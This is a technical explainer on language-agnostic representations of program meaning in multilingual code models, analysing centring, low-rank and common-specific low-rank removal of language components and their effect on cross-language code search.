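# Language-agnostic representations of program meaning in multilingual code models

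## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A multilingual code model is a language model trained on source code in many programming languages. It converts text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and does all further computation on them. *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings* (Utpala, Gu and Chen, 2023) argues that the vector for a piece of code has one part tied to the programming language and another, common to all languages, that represents what the code does. Later studies make similar claims about newer and much larger models. Such a split would be useful for search, because someone could find a Python function's counterpart in a Java codebase by comparing the common parts, and for transfer, because a model could apply what it learned from Python to languages with far less public code.

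Here is a Python function that adds up the decimal digits of a whole number:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    total = 0
    while n > 0:
        total += n % 10
        n //= 10
    return total
```

And here is the same function in Java:

```java
static int digitSum(int n) {
    int total = 0;
    while (n > 0) {
        total += n % 10;
        n /= 10;
    }
    return total;
}
```

The two functions return the same result for any number that fits in a Java `int`. The Java version declares types and encloses blocks in braces, while the Python version indents its blocks and writes whole-number division as `//`. If the claim is right, a model's vectors for the two functions should agree in whatever represents "add up the digits" and differ in whatever represents "Python" or "Java". But the functions also share much of their text, including the names `n` and `total`, the keywords `while`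 and `return`, and the constants 0 and 10, so vectors that encoded only this surface overlap would agree as well.

### From source text to one vector

In *CodeGeeX*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe the usual processing steps for their model, which covers 23 programming languages. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or runs of spaces from a fixed vocabulary of 52,224 entries. Zheng and colleagues reused a tokenizer built for ordinary text, reasoning that code is full of comments and that programmers name things with meaningful words. The model then looks up each token's vector of 5,120 numbers in a table and adds a second vector for the token's position.

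The model uses one table of word vectors for every language, so `total` in the Python function and `total` in the Java function start from the same vector, unless the spaces in front of them lead to different tokens. The two programs therefore share some vectors before the network has computed anything.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (39 in CodeGeeX). Each layer updates every token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, a step called attention, and by transforming each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. In the lowest layers, the hidden state for `total` can reflect little beyond the word and its neighbours. In higher layers, it may also reflect the variable's role, which here is to hold the running sum that the function returns.

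The type of model determines which tokens can influence a hidden state. Encoder models such as CodeBERT and UniXcoder process a finished piece of text, so each hidden state can draw on the code both before and after its token. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) built CodeBERT from RoBERTa, an encoder for natural-language text, and trained it to restore masked tokens and to detect tokens that a generator had swapped for plausible alternatives. UniXcoder's training explicitly aligns code from different programming languages, so any component those languages share in its hidden states is there at least partly by design.

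Generative models such as Llama and Qwen-Coder write text one token at a time and are trained to predict the next token. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. This training never scores a vector for a whole program, so any shared component is a by-product. Utpala and colleagues tested five models, all of them encoders or encoder-decoders (an encoder with a generating half attached). Much of the later work studies generative models. For instance, *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a DeepSeek model of similar size. A result for one type of model does not automatically hold for the other.

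A function of forty tokens has forty hidden states at every layer, but comparing whole programs requires one vector per program. Pooling combines the hidden states into a single vector, called an embedding. Utpala and colleagues mostly average the last layer's hidden states, though they also try the first token's state alone and the output of a small extra network applied to that state. For generative models, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an average weighted by position, so later tokens count for more. This makes sense because only late tokens in these models can draw on most of the program. With averaging, a name that occurs three times in a function contributes three hidden states to the embedding.

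The usual measure of how close two embeddings lie is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A high value means little by itself, since two unrelated programs may also score high. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) therefore takes the average cosine for programs written for the same problem and subtracts the average for randomly mismatched programs, using code of matched length.

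To test whether an embedding contains a piece of information, such as a snippet's programming language, researchers train a probe to predict that information from the embedding. In this literature the probe is usually a linear classifier. For each language, it learns one weight per coordinate, multiplies each coordinate by its weight, and adds the results. It then picks the language with the highest total. Utpala and colleagues trained such a probe on 24,000 snippets per language, and it identified the language of new snippets with high accuracy, so the embedding contains the language in an easily readable form. This doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. When a linear probe fails, a more complicated classifier might still succeed.

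### The additive claim

In its simplest form the claim is a sum:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{e}_{\text{language}} + \mathbf{e}_{\text{shared}}$$

Here **e** is the embedding of a piece of code, the language component depends on the programming language, and the shared component is what remains. Utpala and colleagues took the idea from earlier studies of natural-language models, which had reported a similar split. They call the language component the syntax component and the shared component the semantic component. The equation alone does not justify these names, because a component that stays the same across languages does not necessarily carry meaning.

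The equation can be tested only with conditions on its two components, because any vector can be written as the sum of two others in infinitely many ways. The language component should be much the same for all programs in one language, or at least confined to a few directions. The shared component should be much the same for parallel programs, meaning programs in different languages that solve the same problem.

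In a toy example, each function is represented by a vector with three coordinates. The first is 3 for Python and −3 for Java, and the other two are (1, 0) for adding digits and (0, 1) for multiplying them. The Python digit sum is then (3, 1, 0), the Java digit sum (−3, 1, 0) and the Python digit product (3, 0, 1). The cosine is −0.8 between the two digit sums and 0.9 between the two Python functions. A cosine search starting from the Python digit sum would therefore show language bias, ranking the Python digit product far above the Java digit sum even though the two sums do the same thing. Removing the first coordinate reverses the order, with a cosine of 1 between the two sums and 0 between the sum and the product.

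The same arithmetic would work if the last two coordinates had nothing to do with adding or multiplying. If they instead recorded whether a program calls its variable `total` or `product`, search would improve by just as much.

The claim can fail in three ways. To begin with, the parts may not be separable. Haskell has no `while` loop, so a digit sum in Haskell takes a different shape from the two functions above, and the difference that a language makes to the embedding may vary from one program to the next. In that case no single language component fits them all. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, turn this into a testable condition. They write the internal state of a generative model that has just processed a programming task as

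$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s)$$

where *f* is the function to compute, *λ* the language, *s* the implementation strategy (a loop or recursion, for example) and *Z*₀ whatever all tasks have in common. If the formula holds, the change that turns "add the digits" into "multiply the digits" should be nearly the same vector in every language. The extra term for strategy also exposes something that the two-part sum hides. Java and Python both allow loops and both allow recursion, so a trace of that choice would survive the removal of the language component. Even a shared component that does follow the program's logic may therefore follow how the program works as well as what it returns.

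What remains after removing the language component may also not represent a program's meaning. It includes anything that varies between programs and is consistent across languages, which could be the computation, but also names, constants, subject matter or length.

Finally, the model may not use the shared component. Probes and cosines show what an observer can extract from a vector, but a generative model's next token might depend on something else, such as the wording of the previous line. To settle this, researchers have to intervene, either by ablation (setting chosen neurons to zero to see which abilities get worse) or by steering (adding a vector to the internal state to change what the model generates).

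### Abstraction or aligned surface statistics

Abstraction here means a representation that tracks what a program computes even when wording and syntax change. Christensen and colleagues appeal to the competent programmer, who recognises a graph search as the same piece of work whether it is in Python or Java, recursive or iterative. The rival account attributes the shared component to aligned surface statistics, meaning similarity between vectors that comes from shared wording or similar contexts in the training data and does not track what the code computes. On this account, the two digit sums have similar vectors because both contain `total`, `n` and `% 10`, and because tokens that appear in similar contexts in the training data, such as `def` and `static`, acquire similar vectors.

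A code search model can score well by matching words. In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked programmers to judge the results that several search models returned for English queries. A model that ignores word order scored best, which they attributed to keyword matching. A common error was to return the inverse of the requested function. For example, the query "convert int to string" would return `stringToInt`, which has almost the same words but does the opposite conversion.

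The two accounts disagree about equivalent programs that share no names. Consider this Java function:

```java
static int f(int a) {
    return a > 0 ? a % 10 + f(a / 10) : 0;
}
```

It returns the last digit plus the digit sum of the rest, and 0 when nothing is left, so it computes the same thing as `digit_sum`. Changing `total = 0` to `total = 1` and `+=` to `*=` in the earlier Java function, while keeping every name, produces a function that multiplies digits instead. If the shared component reflects abstraction, the Python digit sum should lie closer to `f` than to this altered function. If it reflects aligned surface statistics, the Python digit sum should lie closer to the altered function.

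Real models may well fall somewhere in between, and renaming is an imperfect test. The function `f` still shares `return`, `%` and 10 with the Python version. If the new names were ordinary synonyms, such as `acc` for `total`, the vectors could stay similar without any matching names because the synonyms occur in similar contexts. A drop in similarity would not by itself refute abstraction either. Names are evidence of what a program does, for human readers too, and a model might need them to form an abstract representation. The informative comparison is with programs that have the same amount of surface overlap but compute something else.

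### Where the parallel programs come from

A study's ability to tell the two accounts apart depends heavily on its data. In *XLCoST*, Zhu, Jain and colleagues (2022) collected 57,661 programs in seven languages from the tutorial site GeeksforGeeks and removed the comments. The site's solutions to a given problem have the same structure and even the same variable names in each language. Some of the programs do not compile, as *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, so they are assumed to be equivalent because they follow the site's template, and nobody has confirmed this by running them all.

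HumanEval-X is smaller and more carefully made. Zheng and colleagues took 164 Python problems and rewrote the prompts, solutions and test cases by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. The tests can be used to check whether a program behaves correctly, but people translating from Python are likely to keep the original variable and function names.

Two of the standard collections contain no deliberately parallel programs. CodeSearchNet, which Husain and colleagues built from about six million GitHub functions in six languages, pairs about two million of them with their English documentation but none with a translation into another programming language. The Stack (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) is a training corpus of 3.1 terabytes of permissively licensed GitHub code in 30 languages, including 191 gigabytes of Python and 7 of Haskell. Utpala and colleagues could still use The Stack to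 estimate the language component, because their methods need samples of each language but no translations.

*CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) collects about 14 million contest submissions in 55 languages to nearly 4,000 problems on the online judges AIZU and AtCoder. Contestants write their own solutions, and Zhu and colleagues complain that the programs differ so much in logic and structure that they align poorly, which is a defect for a translation system. The variation is closer to an advantage for separating abstraction from surface overlap, because independent authors have less reason to choose the same names, provided that the researcher first filters the submissions. The Next Web (2021) reported that they include wrong answers as well as correct ones.

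## How the language component is estimated and removed

To test the split, researchers need to estimate at least one of the two components. Utpala and colleagues estimate the language component and delete it from each embedding. They compare three methods: centring, low-rank decomposition (LRD) and common-specific low-rank decomposition (CS-LRD). Centring subtracts a vector from each embedding. LRD and CS-LRD delete the embedding's projection onto a few estimated directions, which is called subspace removal.

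All three methods start from an estimation set of *n* snippets in each language. Utpala and colleagues drew 10,000 snippets per language from The Stack for their language probe. The snippets don't have to be translations of each other, because the methods use only each language's average vector and the directions in which its vectors spread. But the samples in different languages, such as Python and Java, must contain the same sort of programs on average.

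Four made-up embeddings will serve to illustrate the methods. The first coordinate marks the language, the second sorting and the third searching.

| Program | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Python sort | (2, 1, 0) |
| Python search | (2, 0, 1) |
| Java sort | (−2, 1, 0) |
| Java search | (−2, 0, 1) |

The cosine similarity is 0.8 between the Python sort and search functions but −0.6 between the sort functions in the two languages, so code retrieval would show the same language bias as in the earlier example with the digit functions.

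### Centring

Centring rests on the assumption that all snippets in a language have the same language component. Write **s**ₗ for the component of language *l* and **a**ᵢ for the shared component of snippet *i*. The mean embedding of the language is then

$$\mathbf{m}_l=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{s}_l+\mathbf{a}_i)=\mathbf{s}_l+\bar{\mathbf{a}}_l$$

where the last term is the average shared component in the sample. Utpala and colleagues treat this term as small for large *n*, so they take the mean as an estimate of **s**ₗ and subtract it from every embedding in the language. But a larger sample doesn't make the term small. It only brings it closer to the average over everything people write in that language, and nothing forces that average to be zero.

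Centring leaves each snippet with its shared component minus the average shared component of its language. If that average is the same in every language, all the shared components shift by the same amount and the differences between them are preserved. In the example, the Python mean is (2, ½, ½) and the Java mean is (−2, ½, ½). Subtracting them turns both sorts into (0, ½, −½) and both searches into (0, −½, ½), so the cosine is 1 between the two sorts and −1 between any sort and any search. If the averages differ, the two programs in every parallel pair end up separated by the same leftover vector, so a difference in average content now marks the language.

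*How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) introduced the method for multilingual BERT, an encoder trained on Wikipedia text in many human languages. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) explained the reasoning in more detail in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*. Function words such as "the" occur in so many of a language's sentences that they are prominent in the mean of its sentence representations, while features that vary from sentence to sentence, which presumably carry most of the meaning, average out. In code, the counterparts of function words would include `def` and `self` in Python, or semicolons and access modifiers in Java.

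Libovický and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish 73 languages and used its accuracy to measure how much language identity remained after centring. Centring lowered accuracy on multilingual BERT's averaged hidden states from 96.0 to 85.3 per cent. In a similar test on word vectors that do not depend on context, accuracy fell from 99.5 to 2.3 per cent, equivalent to random guessing among 44 languages.

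The fall to chance is expected mathematically. In logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe, the best weights are all zero when every class has the same mean, so the probe can only guess. The 85 per cent is therefore probably because the subtracted means did not quite match the averages of the vectors the classifier was trained on, or because the training departed from this simple case. After centring, then, a failed linear probe is only weak evidence that language information is gone. Utpala and colleagues report that removing the language component cut their probe's accuracy by at least 70 per cent for every model, and almost to chance for CodeT5+. For centring, this result does little more than confirm that the subtraction worked.

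Centring also requires knowing each snippet's language in advance, because each language has its own mean. Libovický and colleagues therefore call their test an oracle experiment. This is rarely a problem for code, because the file extension usually identifies the language.

### Low-rank decomposition: one subspace per language

A one-line expression and a long class definition are unlikely to contain the same amount of "Python", so LRD lets the language component vary from snippet to snippet. The component must lie within a small set of *r* directions belonging to that language and be at right angles to the shared component.

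To find the directions, Utpala and colleagues stack the *n* embeddings of a language as the rows of a matrix **E**ₗ and apply a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). This standard procedure finds the matrix of rank at most *r* that lies closest to the original:

$$\mathbf{E}_l\approx\mathbf{U}_r\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_r\mathbf{V}_r^{\top}$$

The columns of **V**ᵣ are *r* perpendicular directions that together capture as much of the embeddings' squared length as any *r* directions can. Removing them from an embedding **e** gives

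$$\mathbf{e}_{\text{shared}}=\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{V}_r\mathbf{V}_r^{\top}\mathbf{e}$$

Utpala and colleagues report most of their LRD results for *r* = 10.

The method comes from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*. An earlier paper, *Universal Sentence Representation Learning with Conditional Masked Language Model* (2020), had found that removing only the first principal direction of each language made search results much more evenly mixed across languages. The 2021 paper argued that sentences in one language cluster together despite their different meanings because their vectors share components, and that these components must be the language identity.

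The weak point is that a sample of Python alone cannot show which of its features are peculiar to Python. For any direction **v** of length 1, the average squared projection of the embeddings splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i)^2=(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{m}_l)^2+\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{e}_i)$$

The leading SVD direction is the one that makes this sum largest. Because the mean has not been subtracted, this direction will lie close to the mean if the mean is long compared with the spread. The Python mean includes what all code has in common as well as what is specific to Python. Suppose each of the four example programs had a fourth coordinate equal to 10, standing for "this is code". Python's leading direction would then be (2, ½, ½, 10) scaled to length 1. The language coordinate would account for less than 4 per cent of its squared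 length, so most of the supposed syntax direction would be something Python shares with Java.

The directions after the first have the opposite problem. Every program in the matrix is in Python, so a direction along which the programs differ strongly reflects something other than the language, which may be their length, subject or task. In the original three-coordinate example, Python's second direction is (0, 1, −1) scaled to length 1, which is the contrast between sorting and searching. There, LRD with *r* = 1 gives the same result as centring, and LRD with *r* = 2 reduces all four programs to zero. Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, so removing ten directions will not reduce them to zero, but nothing in the method prevents it from removing meaning.

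Yang and colleagues say they chose SVD over principal component analysis because it is numerically more stable. The choice also affects the result, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, which would remove the vector most likely to encode the language.

Evidence from human languages suggests that the later directions are largely shared. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied the multilingual encoder XLM-R in 88 languages. They ran a separate SVD for each language, centred at that language's mean, and kept enough directions to cover most of its variance (a median of 335 out of 768). Once they had shifted the means together, the subspaces nearly coincided, so representations vary along much the same directions within each language. In layers six to eleven, the average distance between two languages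 was equivalent to rotating a subspace by less than five degrees. If code models behave likewise, LRD with a rank of ten deletes a good deal that belongs to the shared component.

Yang and colleagues also applied their method to a model that had learned to match questions with answers in other languages and already had no language bias. Deleting one direction per language lowered its mean average precision, a search score out of 100, from 62.6 to 59.5, and deleting four lowered it to 56.5. They concluded that the leading directions in such a model carry meaning too.

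### Common-specific low-rank decomposition: one subspace for all languages

CS-LRD looks for language in the differences between languages. Utpala and colleagues put the mean embeddings of ℓ languages side by side as the columns of a matrix **M** and look for the best approximation of the form

$$\mathbf{M}\approx\mathbf{m}_c\mathbf{1}^{\top}+\mathbf{M}_s\boldsymbol{\Gamma}^{\top},\qquad \mathbf{m}_c\perp\text{columns of }\mathbf{M}_s$$

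Here **m**_c is a vector common to all languages, **1** is a column of ones, **M**_s contains *r* directions along which the languages differ, and **Γ** contains each language's coordinates along those directions.

1. Average the columns of **M** and subtract the average from each column.
2. Apply a truncated SVD to the result and keep the *r* leading directions.
3. Add the average back, which gives a smoothed matrix **M′** of language means.
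4. Replace the average by a common vector at right angles to all the differences between the columns of **M′**. With the pseudo-inverse, written ⁺, this vector is **y**/‖**y**‖², where **y** = (**M′**ᵀ)⁺**1**.
5. Subtract the common vector from each column of **M′** and apply the SVD again to obtain **M**_s.

The shared component of an embedding is then **e** − **M**_s**M**_sᵀ**e**, with the same **M**_s for every language. Unlike centring and LRD, this method doesn't need a language label for the snippet.

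The last two steps normally don't change the resulting embeddings. They change the common vector, but the removal formula does not use it, and the new directions usually span the same subspace as those from step 2. CS-LRD therefore deletes the main directions along which language means differ. With two languages and *r* = 1, it deletes the direction of the line through the two means. In the example, the Python mean minus the Java mean is (4, 0, 0), so CS-LRD deletes the first coordinate, which corrects the ranking as it did for the digit functions.

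The extra steps make sense for domain generalisation, the目的 for which Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2020) devised them in *Efficient Domain Generalization via Common-Specific Low-Rank Decomposition*. Domain generalisation means training a classifier on several kinds of data, such as images rotated by different angles, so that it works on a kind that was not in the training data. Piratla and colleagues gave each domain its own final-layer weights, made up of a common part and a domain-specific part, and kept only the common part after training. They needed the common part to be unique, and they proved that the right-angle condition makes it so.

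Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to sentence embeddings in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations*, which first appeared in 2022, replacing Piratla and colleagues' classifiers with language means. They objected that centring and LRD treat each language in isolation and so cannot separate its peculiarities from meaning. They set the common vector aside to protect meaning, but this protects only content that is equally frequent in every language. Where the languages differ in content, the difference goes into **M**_s along with their other differences.

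(In the pseudocode of both Xie and colleagues and Utpala and colleagues, step 1 divides the sum of the means by *d*, the length of an embedding. Piratla and colleagues divide by the number of domains, which is what an average requires. With seven languages and 768 coordinates, the printed version would subtract less than 1 per cent of the average, so it is presumably a misprint.)

### How many directions the means can supply

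The means of ℓ languages differ along at most ℓ − 1 directions, just as two points lie on a line and three lie in a plane. After step 1 the columns of the matrix add up to zero, so the last column is determined by the others. Xie and colleagues therefore require the rank *r* to be smaller than the number of languages and usually set it to one less. Piratla and colleagues prefer to choose the rank by testing. Raising the rank to the maximum removes domain-specific material that a low rank leaves behind, but it also lets in noise that a low rank averages out.

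Utpala and colleagues use a rank of 9 for UniXcoder, StarEncoder and CodeT5+ in code-to-code search, and 6 for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. A rank of 9 requires at least ten language means. XLCoST, the test set for this task, has seven programming languages, which give at most six directions. CodeSearchNet, which they use for searches from English queries, adds Go and Ruby. The two datasets together therefore cover nine languages and give at most eight directions, one too few for a rank of 9.

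The ranks of 9 and 6 fit if English is counted alongside the programming languages. Utpala and colleagues remove an English component from text queries, so they must have estimated one. English would be the tenth language, and ten means allow a maximum rank of 9. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT do not support C, C++ or C#, which leaves six programming languages. With English there are seven means, which allow a maximum rank of 6. This is the most likely explanation, but the paper does not state which means went into the matrix. The ranks could also be the number of programming languages, with English left out. In that case the last direction has a singular value of zero and its orientation depends on rounding error. Removing that direction would probably do little damage, though it would have nothing to do with language.

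If the matrix included English, one of the deleted directions probably separates code from ordinary prose. Programs in the same language may also differ along this direction, for instance in how many comments they contain or how wordy their names are. Removing it would then change comparisons between Python and Java programs for reasons unrelated to the differences between the two languages.

### When the samples differ in topic

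The example so far has used one sort and one search in each language. If the Python sample instead has three sorts for every search, and the Java sample has three searches for every sort, the four programs keep their embeddings but the means become (2, ¾, ¼) for Python and (−2, ¼, ¾) for Java. The difference between the means is (4, ½, −½), which points mostly from Java to Python and slightly from searching to sorting. Projecting out this difference gives the cosines in the last row below.

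| Cosine from the Python sort to | Python search | Java sort | Java search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.80 | −0.60 | −0.80 |
| After removal, balanced samples | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| After removal, unbalanced samples | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

The Java sort still comes first, but the match is no longer perfect, because the projection has deleted part of the meaning along with the language. The largest error is in the score for the Java search, which does the wrong task but now scores 0.61, well above the Python search at 0.14. The correction has replaced a bias toward the query's own language with a bias toward the other language.

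Centring leaves the cosines at 1 and −1 in this example because, with only two tasks, the centred vectors can differ along only one direction. But it distorts their lengths and makes the vector for the Python sort a third as long as the one for the Java sort. With three or more tasks, the angles generally change too.

A language mean also reflects what people typically write in that language. If the Python files in a corpus lean towards data analysis and the Java files towards server software, the difference between the means will point partly from servers to data analysis. Any method that uses this difference will treat some of the contrast in subject matter as a difference between languages. Utpala and colleagues mention this mixing of syntax and meaning as a reason why centring lowered code search scores for some of their models.

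Collecting more files of the same kind does not correct a topic imbalance. Utpala and colleagues estimated the language component from samples of 100 to 25,000 snippets per language, drawing five samples of each size. Even 100 snippets were enough to change search scores markedly, and from 1,000 upwards the results varied little between draws. They concluded that the number of examples matters more than which ones are chosen. But every sample came from the same pool of 50,000 snippets per language from The Stack, and so had roughly the same mix of topics. The experiment therefore shows that random sampling error is small, but it could not have detected a topic imbalance in the pool.

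Changing the source of the text is a better test, but its results for human languages conflict. Yang and colleagues took most of their estimation sentences from Wikipedia, saw minimal differences with other sources, and inferred that the language components are stable across domains. Xie and colleagues compared Wikipedia with text from a general web crawl. The choice made little difference for finding answers to questions, but it mattered for classifying product reviews as positive or negative. On the reviews, multilingual BERT's average accuracy over four languages was 74.7 per cent before any removal. Deleting two directions per language raised it to 75.5 per cent when the directions came from Wikipedia and lowered it to 72.3 per cent when they came from the web crawl.

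The paper's own joint method was also sensitive to the choice of text. With XLM, another multilingual encoder, accuracy on Japanese reviews was 65.2 per cent before removal, 65.4 per cent after removal based on Wikipedia, and 58.2 per cent after removal based on web text. The two sources differ in style as well as topic, so the comparison doesn't isolate topic as the cause. It does show that the estimate can depend on more than the language of the sample, and that search results may look stable even when another task is affected.

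Parallel programs would remove the imbalance. If each Python program in the sample has a Java counterpart with the same shared component, subtracting the Java mean from the Python mean cancels that component, whatever the mix of tasks, and leaves only the language difference. Using unpaired programs is more convenient because most code has no translation, but it requires assuming that the shared component has the same average in both samples, and one cannot check this from the means alone.

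Libovický and colleagues give some idea of how much parallel data can help. They measured how often a sentence's nearest vector in another language was that of its translation, using 3,000 sentences in six languages. With multilingual BERT's averaged hidden states, accuracy was 77.6 per cent without correction and 83.8 per cent after centring. It reached 98.3 per cent with a linear map into English fitted on at most a few thousand translated pairs. A linear map can correct many mismatches besides topic, so its gain over centring does not measure topic imbalance.

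### Whether the removed part is syntax

Utpala and colleagues call the language component "syntax". The best support for this name comes from Xie and colleagues, who used expert ratings of how much the grammar of 36 languages differs from that of English. They compared these ratings with the similarities between languages in the part of the embeddings that their method removes. Across four models, the correlation was 0.64 to 0.75 for the removed part and −0.27 to 0.22 for the part that remained. Syntax gave a closer match than any other kind of linguistic distance in their database. However, languages with similar grammars often have a common ancestor and similar vocabularies, so the correlation cannot show that the method removed grammar.

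Chang and colleagues found that the average differences between languages in XLM-R's hidden states partly reflect which words each language uses. They took hidden states for text in one language, shifted them by the difference between the two languages' means, and projected them onto the second language's subspace. This raised the share of predicted tokens that belonged to the second language's vocabulary from 10 to 47 per cent.

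Utpala and colleagues' study of code includes no comparable test of syntax to support the name. Their probe shows that the removed part identifies the programming language, but many things besides syntax can do that. By convention, the name `digit_sum` suggests Python and `digitSum` suggests Java. Library names, comment style and typical subject matter also hint at the language. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026), a paper on multilingual document search, uses the more careful phrase "language-correlated structure".

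Removing the language component also leaves some syntax behind. A construction that every language in the sample uses equally often, such as a function call with its arguments in parentheses, contributes the same amount to each language's mean. That contribution cancels when CS-LRD compares the means, so it stays in the component that Utpala and colleagues call semantic.

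## What removal does to code search

Utpala and colleagues tested centring, LRD and CS-LRD on five models from 2020 to 2023, all small by current standards. The models were CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT (which extends CodeBERT's training with the flow of data between variables), StarEncoder (another encoder) and CodeT5+ (an encoder-decoder). They estimated each model's language components on GitHub code from The Stack, then used the cleaned embeddings to search XLCoST with queries in code and CodeSearchNet with queries in English. They did not train the models further in the main tests, so any gain there comes from the subtraction or projection alone.

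### Identifying the language before and after

The accuracy of Utpala and colleagues' linear probe fell by at least 70 per cent for every model after they removed the language component. The interpretation of this fall depends on whether they trained a new probe on the cleaned embeddings. They write that they applied a linear classifier "both pre and post transformations", which fits either procedure. Suppose that an embedding marks Python strongly in its first coordinate and faintly in its fourth. A probe trained on the original embeddings could put all its weight on the first coordinate, and its accuracy would drop to chance once that coordinate was removed. A new probe could use the fourth and might still identify every snippet. If Utpala and colleagues reused the old probe, the fall shows only that removal deleted the features on which that probe relied. If they trained a new one, it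 shows that little language information remains that a linear classifier can use.

Even under that stronger reading, the embeddings can still hold a lot of language information. After LRD, a Python embedding has no component in the ten directions deleted for Python. A Java embedding has lost Java's ten directions instead, so it normally still has some component in Python's. Measuring the length of each embedding's component in Python's directions would therefore identify the Python snippets without error. A linear probe cannot measure this length because it only adds up weighted coordinates.

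With CS-LRD, accuracy fell further as the rank rose. Both procedures would produce this result, since each extra direction they remove takes away another difference between the language means. Utpala and colleagues also plotted CodeT5+ embeddings of Go, Python and C# snippets along two main directions. The snippets formed three clusters that disappeared after removal, though the plots cannot show differences along other directions.

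### Three pools of candidates

Search is a harder test of removal, because language information that a linear probe misses can still affect the ranking. Suppose that the query is a Python program and the correct result is its counterpart in C. Utpala and colleagues searched three kinds of pool:

- **One target language:** the pool contains only C programs.
- **Query language excluded:** the pool contains programs in C and several other languages, but none in Python.
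- **Query language included:** the pool contains Python programs as well.

Language bias in the strict sense can appear only in the last pool. The researchers averaged the results over all 42 ordered pairs of XLCoST's seven languages. For CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which support only four of those languages, they averaged over 12 pairs.

The paper does not specify how the pools treat the query itself or its translations into third languages, but UniXcoder's scores suggest that neither is included as a wrong result. If the query were in the pool and counted as wrong, it would always rank first and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) could not exceed 50, but UniXcoder scores 82.58 with the query's language included. If translations into third languages counted as wrong, UniXcoder could not plausibly reach 88.87 in the pool without the query's language, because only one translation can rank first.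 The programs that outrank the correct result must therefore mostly solve other problems.

These are the scores for CodeT5+:

| Pool | Before removal | Centring | LRD (rank 10) | CS-LRD (rank 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target language | 89.51 | 91.35 | 92.18 | 91.14 |
| Query language excluded | 48.99 | 54.99 | 61.33 | 58.13 |
| Query language included | 29.89 | 34.62 | 36.75 | 41.65 |

Utpala and colleagues attribute the drop from 89.51 to 29.89 to language bias. (They give the drop as 59.62 per cent, but it is 59.62 points, or about two thirds of the score.) Yet 40.5 of those points disappear before any program in the query's language enters the pool. A larger pool alone lowers the score, because it contains more wrong programs that can outrank the correct one. Similarity between particular languages probably matters too. C# queries fall from 88.12 to 24.71 in the pool without C#,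 and Java queries from 89.95 to 31.19, whereas Python queries fall only to 65.26. C# and Java share much of their syntax, so a C# query may well retrieve unrelated Java programs before the correct PHP program.

Before removal, adding the query's own language lowers the score by another 19.1 points. CS-LRD raises the final score to 41.65, the best of the three methods, but reduces this drop only slightly, to 16.5 points. The drop grows to 20.4 points with centring and 24.6 with LRD. CS-LRD does somewhat better in relative terms, since the score with the query's language included is 72 per cent of the score without it, compared with 61 per cent before removal. Much language bias remains on either measure, even though the linear probe's accuracy for this model fell almost to chance.

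LRD beats CS-LRD in the first two pools but loses in the third, where it gives some queries worse results than no removal. For C# queries, LRD raises the score from 24.71 to 39.73 when the pool excludes C#, but lowers it from 16.94 to 11.37 when the pool includes C#. The trace that LRD leaves in the embeddings could explain this. After LRD, C# queries and C# candidates have no component in C#'s ten directions. A Java candidate normally keeps a component there, which makes its vector longer without adding to the dot product, so its cosine with the query falls relative to a C# candidate's.

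Utpala and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the effect must vary in strength. In the same pool, the score for C++ queries rises from 17.69 to 41.55 with LRD, but only to 36.87 with CS-LRD.

### Where removal fails or has little to correct

Removal affects the other four models less evenly. The scores below are for embeddings that average the hidden states, with CS-LRD at the ranks given earlier.

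| Model | Pool | Before removal | Centring | LRD | CS-LRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | One target language | 51.2 | 44.9 | 53.9 | 69.3 |
| | Query language excluded | 38.2 | 31.7 | 40.7 | 52.1 |
| | Query language included | 5.9 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 12.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | One target language | 83.1 | 94.0 | 84.5 | 92.9 |
| | Query language excluded | 60.5 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 73.0 |
| | Query language included | 8.2 | 10.3 | 9.8 | 21.4 |
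| StarEncoder | One target language | 79.9 | 89.3 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| | Query language excluded | 47.6 | 50.1 | 50.9 | 53.2 |
| | Query language included | 19.8 | 14.0 | 22.8 | 26.7 |
| UniXcoder | One target language | 97.6 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.7 |
| | Query language excluded | 88.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 89.4 |
| | Query language included | 82.6 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.3 |

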